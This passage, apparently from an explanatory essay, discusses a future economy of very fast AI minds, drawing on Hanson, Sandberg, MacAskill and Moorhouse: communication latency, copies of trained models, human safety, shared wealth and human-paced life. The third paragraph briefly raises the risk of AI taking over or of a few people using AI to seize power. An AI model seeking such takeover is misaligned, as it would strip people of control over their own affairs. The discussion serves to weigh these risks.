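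Dense cities make sense only for very fast minds. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 70% of the speed of light, so a message takes about a tenth of a second to travel 10,000 kilometres and back. To a mind running a thousand times as fast as a person's, every reply would seem to take a minute and a half. Within a city, the wait would be too short to notice. Sandberg adds that the slowest participant sets the pace of any conversation, so fast machines would have a reason to deal mostly with each other.

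Today's AI supports only part of this picture. Companies already train a model once and then run many copies of it, much as Hanson expected. But they train it on data instead of scanning a brain, so there is little reason to expect its copies to want homes, friends or children. Machines also don't need to look like people. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots to be humanoid at first, because most equipment is designed for human bodies, and later to take many specialised forms.

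The speed of such an economy does not determine whether people would be safe in it. Hanson thinks a war between humans and robots is unlikely, because groups that trade and live together rarely fight. MacAskill and Moorhouse take more seriously the risks that AI takes over or that a few people use it to seize power. Hanson's version also requires fast machine institutions to keep respecting the property of people who no longer do much of the work.

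MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe a much better outcome, with longer healthy lives, better government and enough wealth for everyone to live in a way today's billionaires would envy. Fast growth could supply the wealth, but it would reach everyone only if people shared it. The medical advances would need more than growth, since a trial that follows patients for ten years takes ten years however fast the economy grows.

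People might also choose to keep parts of life at a human pace. Daniel Susskind, an economist cited by Dorrell, thinks they may prefer human teachers, artists and psychologists, and may feel morally obliged to keep people involved in medicine and politics. A town that did this could still share in the growth through its investments, as long as the governments and machines around it did not interfere.
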